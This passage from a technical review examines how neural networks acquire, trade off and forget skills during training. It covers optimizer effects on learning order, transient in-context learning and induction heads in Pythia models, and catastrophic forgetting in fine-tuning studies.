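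It also exposes a weakness in the idea of a prerequisite. Minniti and colleagues define a prerequisite as something the network needs, given its current state and training data. By that definition, the parent is not a prerequisite for the 73 children learned first, even though the tasks are built in the same way as before. To tell which quanta are available next, one therefore has to know both how a task is composed and whether the network will find a direct route.

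Learning the parent first also doesn't prove that the network reused it. The child's answer depends on four bits and the parent's on two, so the child might come later simply because it is harder. *Physics of Skill Learning* used an unrelated parity task to rule out this explanation in its own experiment, and the hierarchy would need a similar control. In a larger hierarchy of 60 tasks, learning time was almost exactly inversely proportional to frequency, which accounted for 91% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. Each additional level added only about 14% to the time. Minniti and colleagues interpret this as a mild slowdown with depth and don't take it as evidence of strict prerequisites.

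### Learning to name numbers

The same researchers then looked for quanta in a three-layer transformer trained on a task whose structure they hadn't designed bit by bit. The model learned from 300 examples to turn numerals into words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much the next updates would reduce the loss on every word. They grouped predictions that improved at the same times and treated each group as a sign of one quantum, which gave 13 candidates.

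The researchers used these candidates to build a second model with 36% as many weights as the transformer. Each candidate is a unit in the second model that switches on for some predictions and off for others. Given the same preceding words, the two models chose the same next word 85% of the time. When each had to write out whole numbers unaided, the transformer got 70% right and the second model 46%, since one wrong word makes the whole number wrong.

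The order of learning agreed with the theory. In a finer division into 22 groups, the groups learned later were less common and involved changes to more of the network. The correlation between learning time and the ratio of demand to complexity was −0.77. Complexity here is the number of network components that changed while the group was being learned, so the ratio can be calculated only afterwards. All the groups also come from a single training run.

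The 13 candidate on-off units accounted for 45% to 53% of the variation in the estimated improvements, depending on the layer. The same number of components without the on-off restriction accounted for 75% to 79%, partly because about a fifth of the estimated effects were negative, meaning that an update made some prediction worse. On-off units can't represent negative effects, so the reconstruction leaves out a form of interference between skills.

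None of the units clearly handled zeros inside a number, as in 3002, and the transformer often made mistakes on such numbers. Minniti and colleagues wrote a program for naming numbers, built a model with one unit for each of its 20 steps, and trained a ten-layer transformer to match both that model's internal results and the correct words. Its accuracy on numbers with internal zeros rose from 62% to 89%. The comparison used one seed and had no control with scrambled targets, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The result shows that a network can benefit from being given the right steps, but not how it acquires them unaided.

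### A different optimizer, a different order

In both theories, models learn common skills first, other things being equal, but this depends on the optimizer. Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, treats the gradient of a whole weight matrix as a combination of independent directions and gives each direction the same strength. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares Muon with plain gradient descent on a model that stores facts as links between questions and answers. Under gradient descent, the loss on a fact after time *t* is proportional to 1/(*pt*), where *p* is the fact's frequency, so a fact that is a tenth as common takes ten times as long to reach the same loss. Under a simplified form of Muon, all the facts improve at nearly the same rate.

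Sign descent could do the same only if each fact lined up with individual weights, which is the case where the four-term loss showed no Domino effect. Muon doesn't need this alignment because it finds suitable directions from the gradient itself. The proof assumes that the internal representations of different facts are at right angles, which is at best approximately true in a language model.

Experiments with small language models gave similar results. In *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and tracked the loss on the rarest 5% of tokens. With stochastic gradient descent (ordinary gradient descent on batches), this loss rose throughout the experiment while the loss on other tokens fell. With Muon and a common variant of Adam, the loss on the rarest tokens rose at first and then fell. *How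 Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) reports that small transformers trained on children's stories became accurate on both frequent and rare tokens sooner with Muon than with Adam or gradient descent.

How the number of training steps grows with vocabulary size depends on both the optimizer and the word frequencies. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. If word frequencies are proportional to 1/rank, as they roughly are in text, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size, while the number sign descent needs grows with its square root. If frequencies fall more steeply, a larger vocabulary requires more steps for sign descent but not for gradient descent. When a model learns a skill therefore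 depends on the optimizer and the frequencies of everything else, as well as on the skill's own frequency.

Although Minniti and colleagues derived their priority rule for plain gradient descent, they used Adam in the parity tests of learning order described above. The rule fit those results well, which suggests that it still holds under some change of optimizer. But Li and colleagues' result suggests that it would fail under Muon, at least for facts that differ only in frequency.

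### Competition for room

A network may also have too little room for all the skills in its data. *Physics of Skill Learning* simulated this by giving the Geometry model 10 weights and up to 100 skills. When skills outnumber weights, their directions can't all be at right angles, so progress on one skill can undo progress on another. Some skills never improved, and some ended up worse than at the start.

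*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) treats the use of a model's limited capacity as a packing problem. An ideal model stores whatever reduces its loss most per unit of capacity, so it stores none of the facts from a source until the source is common enough, or the model large enough, to make them worth storing.

The closest test in language models is *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), which begins with a simplified network that has room for a fixed number of features. A feature's usefulness is the frequency of its task multiplied by its importance within the task, and the best network keeps the most useful features. Suppose two tasks have frequencies of 0.85 and 0.15, and the features of each have importance 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The usefulness of the common task's features is then 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09, and that of the rare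 task's best feature is 0.15. A network with room for two features uses both for the common task, so it needs room for at least three to learn anything about the rare one.

The researchers then trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with examples of two invented tasks: comparing tokens according to a hidden order, and addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock. They varied how often the examples appeared, from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. The models learned the comparison task earlier when it was more frequent, and only the larger models learned it when it was rare. The models could also compare pairs of tokens that were not in the training data, so they had done more than memorize examples.

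The model ended with a higher loss on the task when Huang and colleagues inserted 100 examples every 100 batches than when they inserted one example in every batch, even though the total number of examples was the same. They attribute this to forgetting, in which updates for ordinary text erase what a small model has just learned about the rare task before the next examples arrive. A larger model keeps more of what it has learned and can build on it.

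The researchers looked for this interference directly by comparing the gradient from ordinary text with the direction that would most improve performance on the comparison task, using the neurons most involved in that task. The cosine between the two, which is 0 when they are at right angles, averaged 0.10 in the model with 20 million weights and varied widely between batches. It stayed close to 0 in the model with a billion weights.

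This is good evidence that larger models suffer less from overwriting, but it doesn't test the Resource model. In the Geometry model, the skills' gradients are at right angles from the start (their cosine is 0), yet the common skill still holds back the rare one because it determines most of the signs. Testing for that kind of competition would require measuring the updates after the optimizer rescales them.

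*Physics of Skill Learning* tested one idea on a language model. It trained a small GPT-2 for 10,000 steps and gave extra weight to tokens with a high loss, reasoning that rare skills should keep a high loss for longer. Using the extra weight for the first 2,000 steps sped up training the most, while using it for much longer reduced the benefit or slowed training down. The paper suggests that many of the tokens that still had a high loss by then were unpredictable. The early gain is consistent with competition between skills, but it would also be expected if skills were independent and the rare ones needed a stronger training signal.

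## How one strategy replaces another during training

Different ways of doing the same task can also compete. Suppose a prompt lists countries with their capitals, including France, and then asks for the capital of France. A model can copy "Paris" from the prompt or recall it from its weights. Both give the same answer, so a model could switch from one to the other during training without any change in accuracy. In small transformers trained on artificial tasks, in-context learning (using the examples in the prompt) often appears early and then fades, even though the training data stays the same. Researchers call this transient in-context learning. It is much less clear whether it happens in language models trained on ordinary text.

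### Tests with flipped labels

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to label images of characters. As in their 2024 study of induction heads, the model saw two labeled images and had to label a third. This time, each of 12,800 kinds of character kept the same label throughout training, and one of the two labeled images always showed the same kind of character as the third. The model could therefore look up the label in the prompt or memorize each character's label. To distinguish these strategies over the course of training, the researchers tested the model on prompts that contradicted the training data.

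Suppose that character X always had label 24 in training and character Y always had label 25. The following test prompts all end with an unlabeled X:

| Labeled examples in the prompt | Answer from reading the examples | Answer from stored labels |
|---|---|---|
| X is 0, Y is 1 | 0 | None that fits |
| X is 25, Y is 24 (flipped) | 25 | 24 |
| V is 24, W is 31 | None, as X is missing | 24 |
| V is 47, W is 31 | None, as X is missing | 24, which is not in the prompt |

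Early in training, when the labels in the prompt were flipped, the model mostly followed the prompt. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it showed signs of both strategies but shifted towards using stored labels. By the end, it always gave the stored label on flipped prompts. It also chose the right label 98.7% of the time when that label was in the prompt but next to the wrong character.

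But when the right label was missing from the prompt, the model did barely better than chance. Its final strategy was therefore a hybrid that used stored associations to choose among the labels in the prompt. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. On ordinary training sequences, it gives the same answers as in-context learning.

### Old heads in a new role

The early strategy relies on induction heads, which here copy the label after the matching character. Singh and colleagues found that when the hybrid replaced this strategy, the second-layer heads kept doing nearly the same job, attending to a label and copying it to the output. The first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous position, which links each label to the character before it, to attending to the current position. The researchers believe that these heads came to turn each label into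 a representation of the character it belonged to in training, but they couldn't confirm this directly.

To find out which change mattered, they combined weights from different checkpoints of the same run. In one experiment, they gave every checkpoint the second layer and readout from the end of training. After the initial plateau, these combined models behaved almost exactly like the originals, including during the shift from in-context learning to the hybrid, so changes in the second layer can't have driven the shift. In another experiment, they froze the first layer at a chosen checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones. The model's behavior stayed as it was at the chosen checkpoint.

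Since the strategies have parts in common, learning one might help with the other. To test this, the researchers trained a model on data in which the labels changed from sequence to sequence, so only in-context learning could work. The model made little progress for a long time, even though in-context learning had appeared quickly when the hybrid was also possible. A new model learned the same data quickly when it was given the second layer from the end of the original run.

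That second layer came from a model that had once used in-context learning, so it might have kept something from that phase. The researchers therefore trained another model on sequences that only the hybrid could solve, and took its second layer at various points in training. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million sequences allowed in-context learning to develop, but earlier and later ones did not. The later ones had probably become too specialized.

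The hybrid can also prevent in-context learning from emerging. When the researchers switched the hybrid-only model to the original data early in its training, in-context learning appeared for a while and then faded. When they switched it later, in-context learning never appeared. In-context learning needs the parts that the two strategies share, but it also has to start developing before the hybrid is too well established. Singh and colleagues use the word "coopetition", meaning cooperation between competitors, for this relationship.

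### A mathematical model of the race

The group's earlier model of induction heads had three quantities whose product had to reach 1. The new model has two such products, with two factors in common. Reduced to single numbers, the loss is

L = [(1 − *abc*)² + μ](1 − *dbc*)² + α*a*²*d*².

The product *abc* is the strength of in-context learning, and *dbc* is the strength of the hybrid. Both products share *b* and *c*, which represent the second layer, while *a* and *d* represent the two roles of the first layer. Because the formula multiplies the two errors, either strategy can reduce the loss on its own. The constant μ leaves some loss even when in-context learning is perfect, and α sets the penalty when the first layer plays both roles at once.

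Singh and colleagues set both constants to 0.1. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1 and *d* is 0, the loss is 0.1, and a small increase in *d* still reduces it. As *d* grows, the penalty pushes *a* down, until *a* is 0, *d* is 1 and the loss is 0. The hybrid reuses *b* and *c*, which have already been learned. In the full model, *a* is a list of 20 numbers and *d* a list of 160, which makes *d* slower to learn. In simulations of the full model, in-context learning rises first, and then the hybrid replaces it.

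In the simulations, the hybrid also got slightly worse for a moment, just as in-context learning was nearly complete. The researchers then checked the real transformer and found a similar bump in its loss on the hybrid test. They don't fully understand the bump, but it is better evidence for the model than the rise and fall, which they designed the model to reproduce.

If μ is 0, the loss is already 0 once in-context learning is perfect, and nothing pushes *d* to grow. In the original task, the labeled X and the unlabeled X were different drawings, so in-context learning had to match one drawing to another, while the hybrid only had to match a drawing to a fixed label. To try to remove the pressure on *d*, the researchers used the same drawing in both places, and in-context learning then lasted until the end of training. It also lasted in a 12-layer transformer, but that evidence is weaker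 because the comparison run with different drawings had not completely lost in-context learning either.

### Weighing loss against complexity

A strategy with a higher final loss can therefore appear first if it is faster to learn. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) try to predict when another strategy will replace it, based on how well each strategy fits the data and how complicated it is. Their account describes only the model's behavior, so it doesn't require access to the weights.

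Researchers have compared a transformer with two ideal predictors. Suppose training used two urns of red and blue balls, one with 90% red balls and the other with 10%. Someone then draws 60 red and 40 blue balls from an unknown urn. A memorizing predictor assumes the urn is one of the two training urns, so it gives the next ball a 90% chance of being red. A generalizing predictor assumes the urn could have any mixture, so it gives a 60% chance. The memorizing predictor does better on the training urns and worse on new ones.

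Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers in three settings:

- In the urn setting, the model predicts the next ball from those already drawn.
- In linear regression, it sees inputs and noisy outputs of an unknown linear function and predicts the output for a new input.
- In classification, it sees labeled items and has to label a noisy copy of one of them.

Task diversity, *D*, is the number of different urns, functions or labeled items in the training data. With few tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor from early on. With an intermediate number, they first resembled the generalizing predictor and later the memorizing one. With many tasks, they stayed close to the generalizing predictor for most or all of training.

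The researchers describe all these cases with a weighted average of the two predictions, M (memorizing) and G (generalizing):

prediction = *w*M + (1 − *w*)G, with *w* = 1/(1 + e^−η).

The weight *w* depends on how far the evidence for memorizing outweighs its complexity:

η = γ*N*^(1−α) Δ*L* − Δ*K*, where Δ*K* = ln 2 · (*K*_M^β − *K*_G^β).

*N* is the number of training steps, and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. *K*_M and *K*_G measure the predictors' complexity. To estimate them, the researchers compressed the code and data each predictor needs and took the size of the smallest file. A memorizing predictor has to store every task, so its file grows with *D*.

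Only three parameters are free, and their values differ between settings. γ sets how much the loss difference counts, β sets how strongly complexity counts, and α (unrelated to the α in the race model) makes later training steps add less evidence than earlier ones. The memorizing predictor's weight is 5% when η is −3, 50% when η is 0, and 95% when η is 3. Early in training, *N* is small and the complexity term dominates, which favors generalizing. The loss term grows with *N* and can eventually outweigh the complexity term.

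The researchers fitted the three parameters to checkpoints from 11 training runs, using only some combinations of training time and diversity. The formula also closely predicted the transformers' outputs for the combinations left out of the fit. They repeated this for 72 sets of conditions, which differed in network width, prompt length and the size of the tasks. On average, R² was 0.97 for linear regression, rank correlation was 0.97 for urns, and agreement was 0.92 for classification. The weight *w* also had a correlation of at least 0.98 with how close each transformer was to the memorizing predictor, although the researchers had not fitted it to that measure.

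Setting η to 0 gives the step at which the two predictors have equal weight:

*N*\* = (Δ*K* / (γΔ*L*))^(1/(1−α)).

More tasks make memorizing more complex, which raises Δ*K*. They also bring the two predictors closer together, which lowers Δ*L*. Because the exponent is greater than 1, these changes together delay the transition considerably. If α were 0.5, for instance, doubling Δ*K* and halving Δ*L* would make the transition take 16 times as long. In the urn setting, the measured transition times grew faster than in proportion to diversity, as predicted, but the last two transitions came later than the formula implied. If the two predictors became almost identical, then under the formula the transition would come so late that the model would keep generalizing through any practical training run.

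This account is unusually accurate for so few parameters, but it applies to settings where two known predictors explain nearly all the behavior. It also covers training only after the transformer resembles one of those predictors, so it can't explain why Singh and colleagues' model got stuck on a plateau when only in-context learning could work. The size of a compressed file may also be a poor guide to how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement, which the researchers call a crucial limitation.

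### A measure of complexity taken from the weights

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) measure the complexity of the trained network itself. They use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions. The theory's measure of complexity, λ, is roughly the number of weights that have to be set precisely. They estimate λ by sampling settings of the weights near the trained ones and calculating how much the loss rises on average.

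The theory is about Bayesian inference, which keeps track of how probable each solution is as data arrives. After *n* examples, the log-odds in favor of the generalizing solution are approximately

(λ_M − λ_G) ln *n* − (ℓ_G − ℓ_M)*n*,

where ℓ is the average loss of each solution. Complexity counts in proportion to ln *n* and loss in proportion to *n*, so a solution with a lower loss wins in the end, however complex it is. If the complexity gap is 10 and the loss gap is 0.01, the change comes after about 9,100 examples. With double the complexity gap and half the loss gap, it comes after about 42,600, or 4.7 times as many. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula gives a factor of 16 for the same changes if α is 0.5, so the two accounts can differ a lot on timing even though both involve a tradeoff between loss and complexity.

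Carroll and colleagues tested the tradeoff on two-layer transformers trained for linear regression. With between 16 and 128 training tasks, the transformers first approached ridge regression, a standard method that also works for new tasks, and then specialized in the training tasks. With 362 tasks or more, they reached ridge regression and stayed there. As the theory requires, the difference in loss between the two solutions shrank as the number of tasks grew. The measured complexity of the specialized networks also rose, passing that of the ridge networks at around the number of tasks where the temporary ridge phase first appeared. But it stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks only partly matched the ideal memorizing solution.

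The runs with 362 or more tasks are a problem for the theory, which implies that ridge regression should always give way eventually. Carroll and colleagues suggest that those networks were too small, were trained too briefly or had lost the ability to change, or that gradient descent differs from Bayesian inference in this respect. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even at high task diversity their transformers drifted slowly towards memorizing, which supports the explanation that the runs were too short.

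Networks don't always move from a simple solution to a complex one. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and much later finds a simpler rule that also works on new ones. Carroll and colleagues note that their tradeoff between loss and complexity doesn't explain grokking without further terms in the theory.

### The decline of induction in Pythia-70M

A small language model trained on text shows a change that looks similar. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured the highest induction score of any head at checkpoints of several Pythia models. The score is close to 1 if a head attends as an induction head does. The highest score rose sharply in all the models at around two billion tokens. In Pythia-70M, it later fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, less than a quarter of the way through the full run.

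The finished Pythia-70M is also poor at copying. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, gave Pythia models random tokens that began to repeat and checked whether each model continued the repetition. Pythia-70M chose the right token in 2% to 7% of cases. The model with 160 million weights did so in 45% to 60%, and every model with 410 million or more did so in at least 93%.

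The decline may mean that the model replaced induction with another strategy, or that it simply deteriorated. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that Pythia models with up to 410 million weights got worse at predicting their own training text late in the run. Pythia-160M's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at its last. They attribute the deterioration to the readout. The smaller models represent each position with fewer than 1,000 numbers, too few to express all the next-token probabilities that text requires, and their readouts eventually degenerate.

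Deterioration seems at least as plausible as replacement for Pythia-70M. In the race model and in both theories of complexity, the new strategy replaces the old one because it has a lower loss on the training data, but Pythia-70M's loss on its training text eventually rose. On the other hand, its induction score also worsened, and a faulty readout wouldn't necessarily cause that, because the score measures where a head attends. Checking whether the induction score and the loss began to worsen at the same checkpoints would help, as would testing the model on flipped labels. Howe's measurements tracked only copying and the heads involved in it, so they couldn't identify a replacement.

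### Larger models trained on text

Pythia models with at least 410 million weights show no comparable loss of copying and still copied almost perfectly at the end of training. Niu and colleagues found that these models copied common tokens better than rare ones, but the gap was largest when copying first appeared, then narrowed and became stable. One might expect it to widen if the models had moved from reading the prompt towards relying on stored associations. Performance at translating single words from examples in the prompt kept improving well into the later stages of training.

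In their closest equivalent to a flipped-label test, the model has to suppose that Canada and Germany have switched capitals. The prompt gives Canada's capital as Berlin, and the model has to give Germany's as Ottawa. Performance fluctuated during training, so the results don't clearly show a shift in either direction. The model also has to recall that Ottawa is Canada's real capital, so the test doesn't separate reading the prompt from recall as cleanly as flipped labels do.

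The theories offer reasons why in-context learning might last in such models. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula predicts a very late transition when tasks are highly diverse, as they are in ordinary text. Names and phrases also tend to recur in exactly the same form, like the drawings that preserved in-context learning in Singh and colleagues' experiments. But wider networks memorized more in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, which would favor an earlier transition in larger models. Nobody can yet calculate the loss and complexity terms for ordinary text, so the persistence of in-context learning there only weakly supports these theories. In-context learning can also collapse within 2,000 steps when further training abruptly switches to another language, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, but the change in data causes that loss.

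There is better evidence that larger models change how they learn from a prompt while keeping the ability. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tracked induction heads and function-vector heads in seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Function-vector heads summarize the task that the prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had strong induction scores earlier in training, which declined as the heads took on the new role. No head changed in the other direction. Accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt rose throughout.

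In finished models with more than a billion weights, removing function-vector heads greatly reduced this accuracy. Removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, as long as the function-vector heads stayed in place. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models develop the more effective mechanism. Alternatively, the changing heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention is more spread out. Removing induction heads during training would test whether the later mechanism depends on them. Induction doesn't disappear from these models, since the average score of the strongest induction heads levels off or falls slightly.

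Larger models can also start with a strategy that gives wrong answers. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". At step 2,000, Pythia-160M ranked the correct name above the repeated one only 32% of the time, worse than guessing, even though its loss on ordinary text was falling. The same dip occurred in all nine other runs they checked at that size and in the models with 410 million and one billion weights.

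A group of attention heads caused part of the error by copying the repeated name. When the researchers changed the first mention of the name in those heads' input, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name. A different head later learned to make the repeated name less likely. In Pythia-160M, this head gave the second mention of the name less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. When the researchers copied only this head's final weights into the step-2,000 model, accuracy rose from 32% to 69%. Similar transplants raised accuracy to 89% and 81% in the two larger models.

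Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights, two GPT-2 runs and an OLMo model. Disrupting what the model computed from the repetition improved its answers early in training but made them much worse by the end. The researchers don't know why copying develops before suppression. Suppressing a name may be useless until something else in the model promotes it, or copying may help the model predict the training text sooner.

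## What fine-tuning does to skills already learned

Fine-tuning trains a model on new data, usually covering a much narrower set of tasks than the original data, and models often get worse at whatever the new data leaves out. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A lower score can mean that fine-tuning damaged the mechanism behind a skill, or that the mechanism still works but the usual request no longer triggers it.

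### How training on one example changes other answers

Skills share weights, so a step that improves the answer to one example also changes the answers to others. For a small step of gradient descent on a new example, the loss on an old example changes by approximately

Δ*L*_old ≈ −η ∇*L*_old · ∇*L*_new.

Here η is the learning rate and each ∇*L* is an example's gradient. To get the product, multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results. Suppose a model has two weights, η is 0.01 and the new example's gradient is (2, 1):

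| Gradient of the old example | Product | Change in its loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | −0.03 | Transfer |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | None |
| (−1, 0) | −2 | +0.02 | Forgetting |

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) studies how such effects build up over many steps. It splits the effect of one step on another example into three factors: how far the model's prediction on the new example is from its target, how similarly the network processes the two examples, and how changes in token scores alter token probabilities. The first factor shrinks as the model learns the new example, and so does that example's influence on others.

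To test the formula, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, trained five models on multiple-choice questions they had answered wrongly, then retested them on questions they had answered correctly. They split the old questions with negative products into thirds by strength of conflict and compared the strongest third with the weakest. On MMLU, a Qwen model with seven billion weights forgot 36% of the strongest third and 0.9% of the weakest. In one of the 20 comparisons, though, the two groups hardly differed (12.6% and 11.1%).

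The formula predicts forgetting much less accurately over whole fine-tuning runs on varied text. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned OLMo-1B separately on 85 tasks and measured the rise in loss on about 140,000 pretraining documents. The correlation between gradient products and forgetting was 0.06. By contrast, multiplying a fixed fragility for each document by a fixed strength for each task accounts for more than half of the variation in forgetting, so some documents are evidently easy to forget whatever the model learns next.

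One reason for the poor fit is that gradients change during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026) show in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that one example's influence on another can change sign between stages. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) gives another reason. The gradient of a fully learned task is zero, so the first-order term vanishes and forgetting depends on curvature. If the weights move a distance *d* in a direction where the old task's loss has curvature *h*, that loss rises by about ½*hd*², so moving twice as far raises it about four times as much.

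### When the usual request stops working

According to *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), Kotha and colleagues suggested in 2024 that fine-tuning distorts how a model infers which task it faces, rather than erasing its capabilities. *When Skills Remain but Access Fails*, by Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026), is the clearest recent test of this idea.

The models learned to turn requests into workflows for software tools. For example, one request is to pay an electricity bill and then attend an online meeting about managing such bills. The model has to write the exact identifiers of two skills, fill in the details for each, and link the first to the second. An answer counts as correct only if every part is right.

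The researchers divided 100 skills into five families and trained models on one family after another. They looked most closely at the switch from the second family, language and speech, to the third, retrieval and understanding. Before the switch, the models solved 77% to 84% of the 408 test requests from the second family. The researchers then tested the models at every second training step, with and without a cue that named the right skills. They compared supervised fine-tuning with two reinforcement learning methods: GRPO, which is widely used, and SKILL0, which gradually removes written skill descriptions from the prompt.

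| Training method | Weights | First step with a score of 0% | Score at step 126, no cue | Score at step 126, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8 billion | 8 | 0% | 55% |
| GRPO | 8 billion | 6 | 0% | 37% |
| SKILL0 | 4 billion | 18 | 0% | 83% |

The cue consists of the exact identifiers of the skills the request needs. It leaves out the details, links and format of the answer, but the identifiers are themselves part of the answer. To check how much the cue reveals, Qiu and colleagues gave it to the original model, which had learned none of the families. It scored 0% on the second family. At a checkpoint where the cue raised the fine-tuned model's score from 0% to 70%, describing the right skill in ordinary words left the score at 0%.

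So the fine-tuned model kept something, but it may have been little more than the answer format and a memory of which fields go with which skill. The original model also scored 70% when it received the correct argument fields as well as the identifiers.

The fall to zero may also overstate how much the model lost. The identifiers include the name of the skill's family, so a model that had started writing the third family's name everywhere would fail every request from the second. The change was sudden, which fits this explanation. In a supervised run with a much lower learning rate, the score on the second family fell from 79% at step 30 to 0% at step 35, when the score on the third had reached only 19%. If the 11 skills had been damaged separately, they would probably have declined less uniformly.

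Later training can destroy the skills that the cue recovers. In another SKILL0 run, the score with the cue fell from 85% to 0% within 20 steps. After training on all five families, how much the cue recovered depended on how the researchers had tried to protect earlier skills. With O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for different tasks at right angles to each other, the model scored 0% on the first four families without the cue. With the cue, it scored 81%, 70% and 72% on the second, third and fourth, but only 1% on the first. With EWC, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, the cue recovered only the fourth. Evidently, keeping updates apart can protect the mechanism behind a skill without protecting the link that lets a request activate it.

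### Math, search and shopping in sequence

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, followed a sequence closer to the way developers train AI agents. They took a Qwen3 model with eight billion weights and trained it on math, then on answering questions with a search engine, then on serving customers of an online shop, and finally on following precise instructions. These are its scores on the main test for each skill:

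| After this stage | Math | Search | Shopping | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Math | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Shopping | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

Math training helped with search, and search training did little harm to math. Shopping training then erased nearly all the gains in both. The researchers call shopping the most durable of the first three skills, but only one training stage came after it, compared with two after search and three after math. The table better supports the conclusion that the damage depends on what the model learns next.

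The size of the updates may be part of the explanation. Supervised fine-tuning typically changed the weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning. The search and shopping stages both began with supervised fine-tuning on examples of tool use, while the other two stages used only reinforcement learning. By the curvature formula, an update three times as large does nine times the damage if its direction is equally harmful. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the search stage also included supervised fine-tuning and lowered the math score by only 2.5 points.

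Wang and colleagues also found that the reinforcement learning updates for the four tasks were almost exactly at right angles, which they take as a sign that the tasks change the weights in different ways. This is weak evidence of conflict, since two random directions among billions of weights would also be nearly at right angles. The shopping update conflicts with search if it raises the loss on search, and the angle between the two updates doesn't determine whether it does.

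Their comparison of individual tokens is more informative. They took answers to science questions that the model had written after the math stage and checked whether later checkpoints would have chosen the same tokens. Where the math checkpoint was fairly certain, the final model chose the same token 99.7% of the time. At the uncertain positions, about 6% of the total, it did so 68% of the time. Most of the text would have been the same, but one different token at an uncertain position can make a long solution fail.

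The last stage raised the search score from 14.6 to 33.5 without any search training. Instruction training also raised the original model's search score, from 13.3 to 26.4. A general benefit of instruction training, rather than the return of a hidden skill, could therefore account for about 13 of the 19 points gained in the last stage.

One network could hold most of all four skills, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the losses. The researchers trained the final model further on its own answers, using the checkpoint from each stage as the teacher for that stage's task. The resulting model scored 21.3 in math, 45.2 in search, 27.7 in shopping and 84.6 in following instructions. When they instead trained the shopping checkpoint with only the search checkpoint as a teacher, search recovered to 48.4 but shopping fell from 34.0 to 15.8.

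### Circuits that move during fine-tuning

If researchers knew which components carry out a skill, they could try to fine-tune only those. *Navigating by Old Maps*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), tests whether a circuit found before fine-tuning is a good enough guide to which components to train. A circuit is the set of components and connections that matter most for a task. To find it, the researchers disrupt connections one at a time and measure how much the output changes.

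Researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic and choosing between gendered pronouns, along with general questions meant to preserve other abilities. Each time they examined a model, they added up how much each connection's effect had changed since the start. The circuits changed considerably, even for the pronoun task, on which accuracy was already above 85%. Connections involving attention heads changed most. Those in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge, changed less.

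The researchers then trained only the 800 components that the initial circuit marked as important for a task. On arithmetic, this worked better than training everything, but no better than training 800 components chosen at random in the same proportions. Using a circuit taken from the end of an earlier, unrestricted run worked better. The initial circuit hadn't helped because it was out of date, but a developer can only get the later circuit by first completing a full fine-tuning run.

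A model can keep a skill while the circuit behind it changes, as with the attention heads that change roles during pretraining. Damage to the original circuit therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the skill, and a circuit that looks intact may no longer be the one in use.

### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Several studies find that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights on math, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

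Their explanation is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to what the model already does. They measure closeness by the KL divergence on the new task:

KL = Σ *p*₀(*y*) ln(*p*₀(*y*)/*p*(*y*)),

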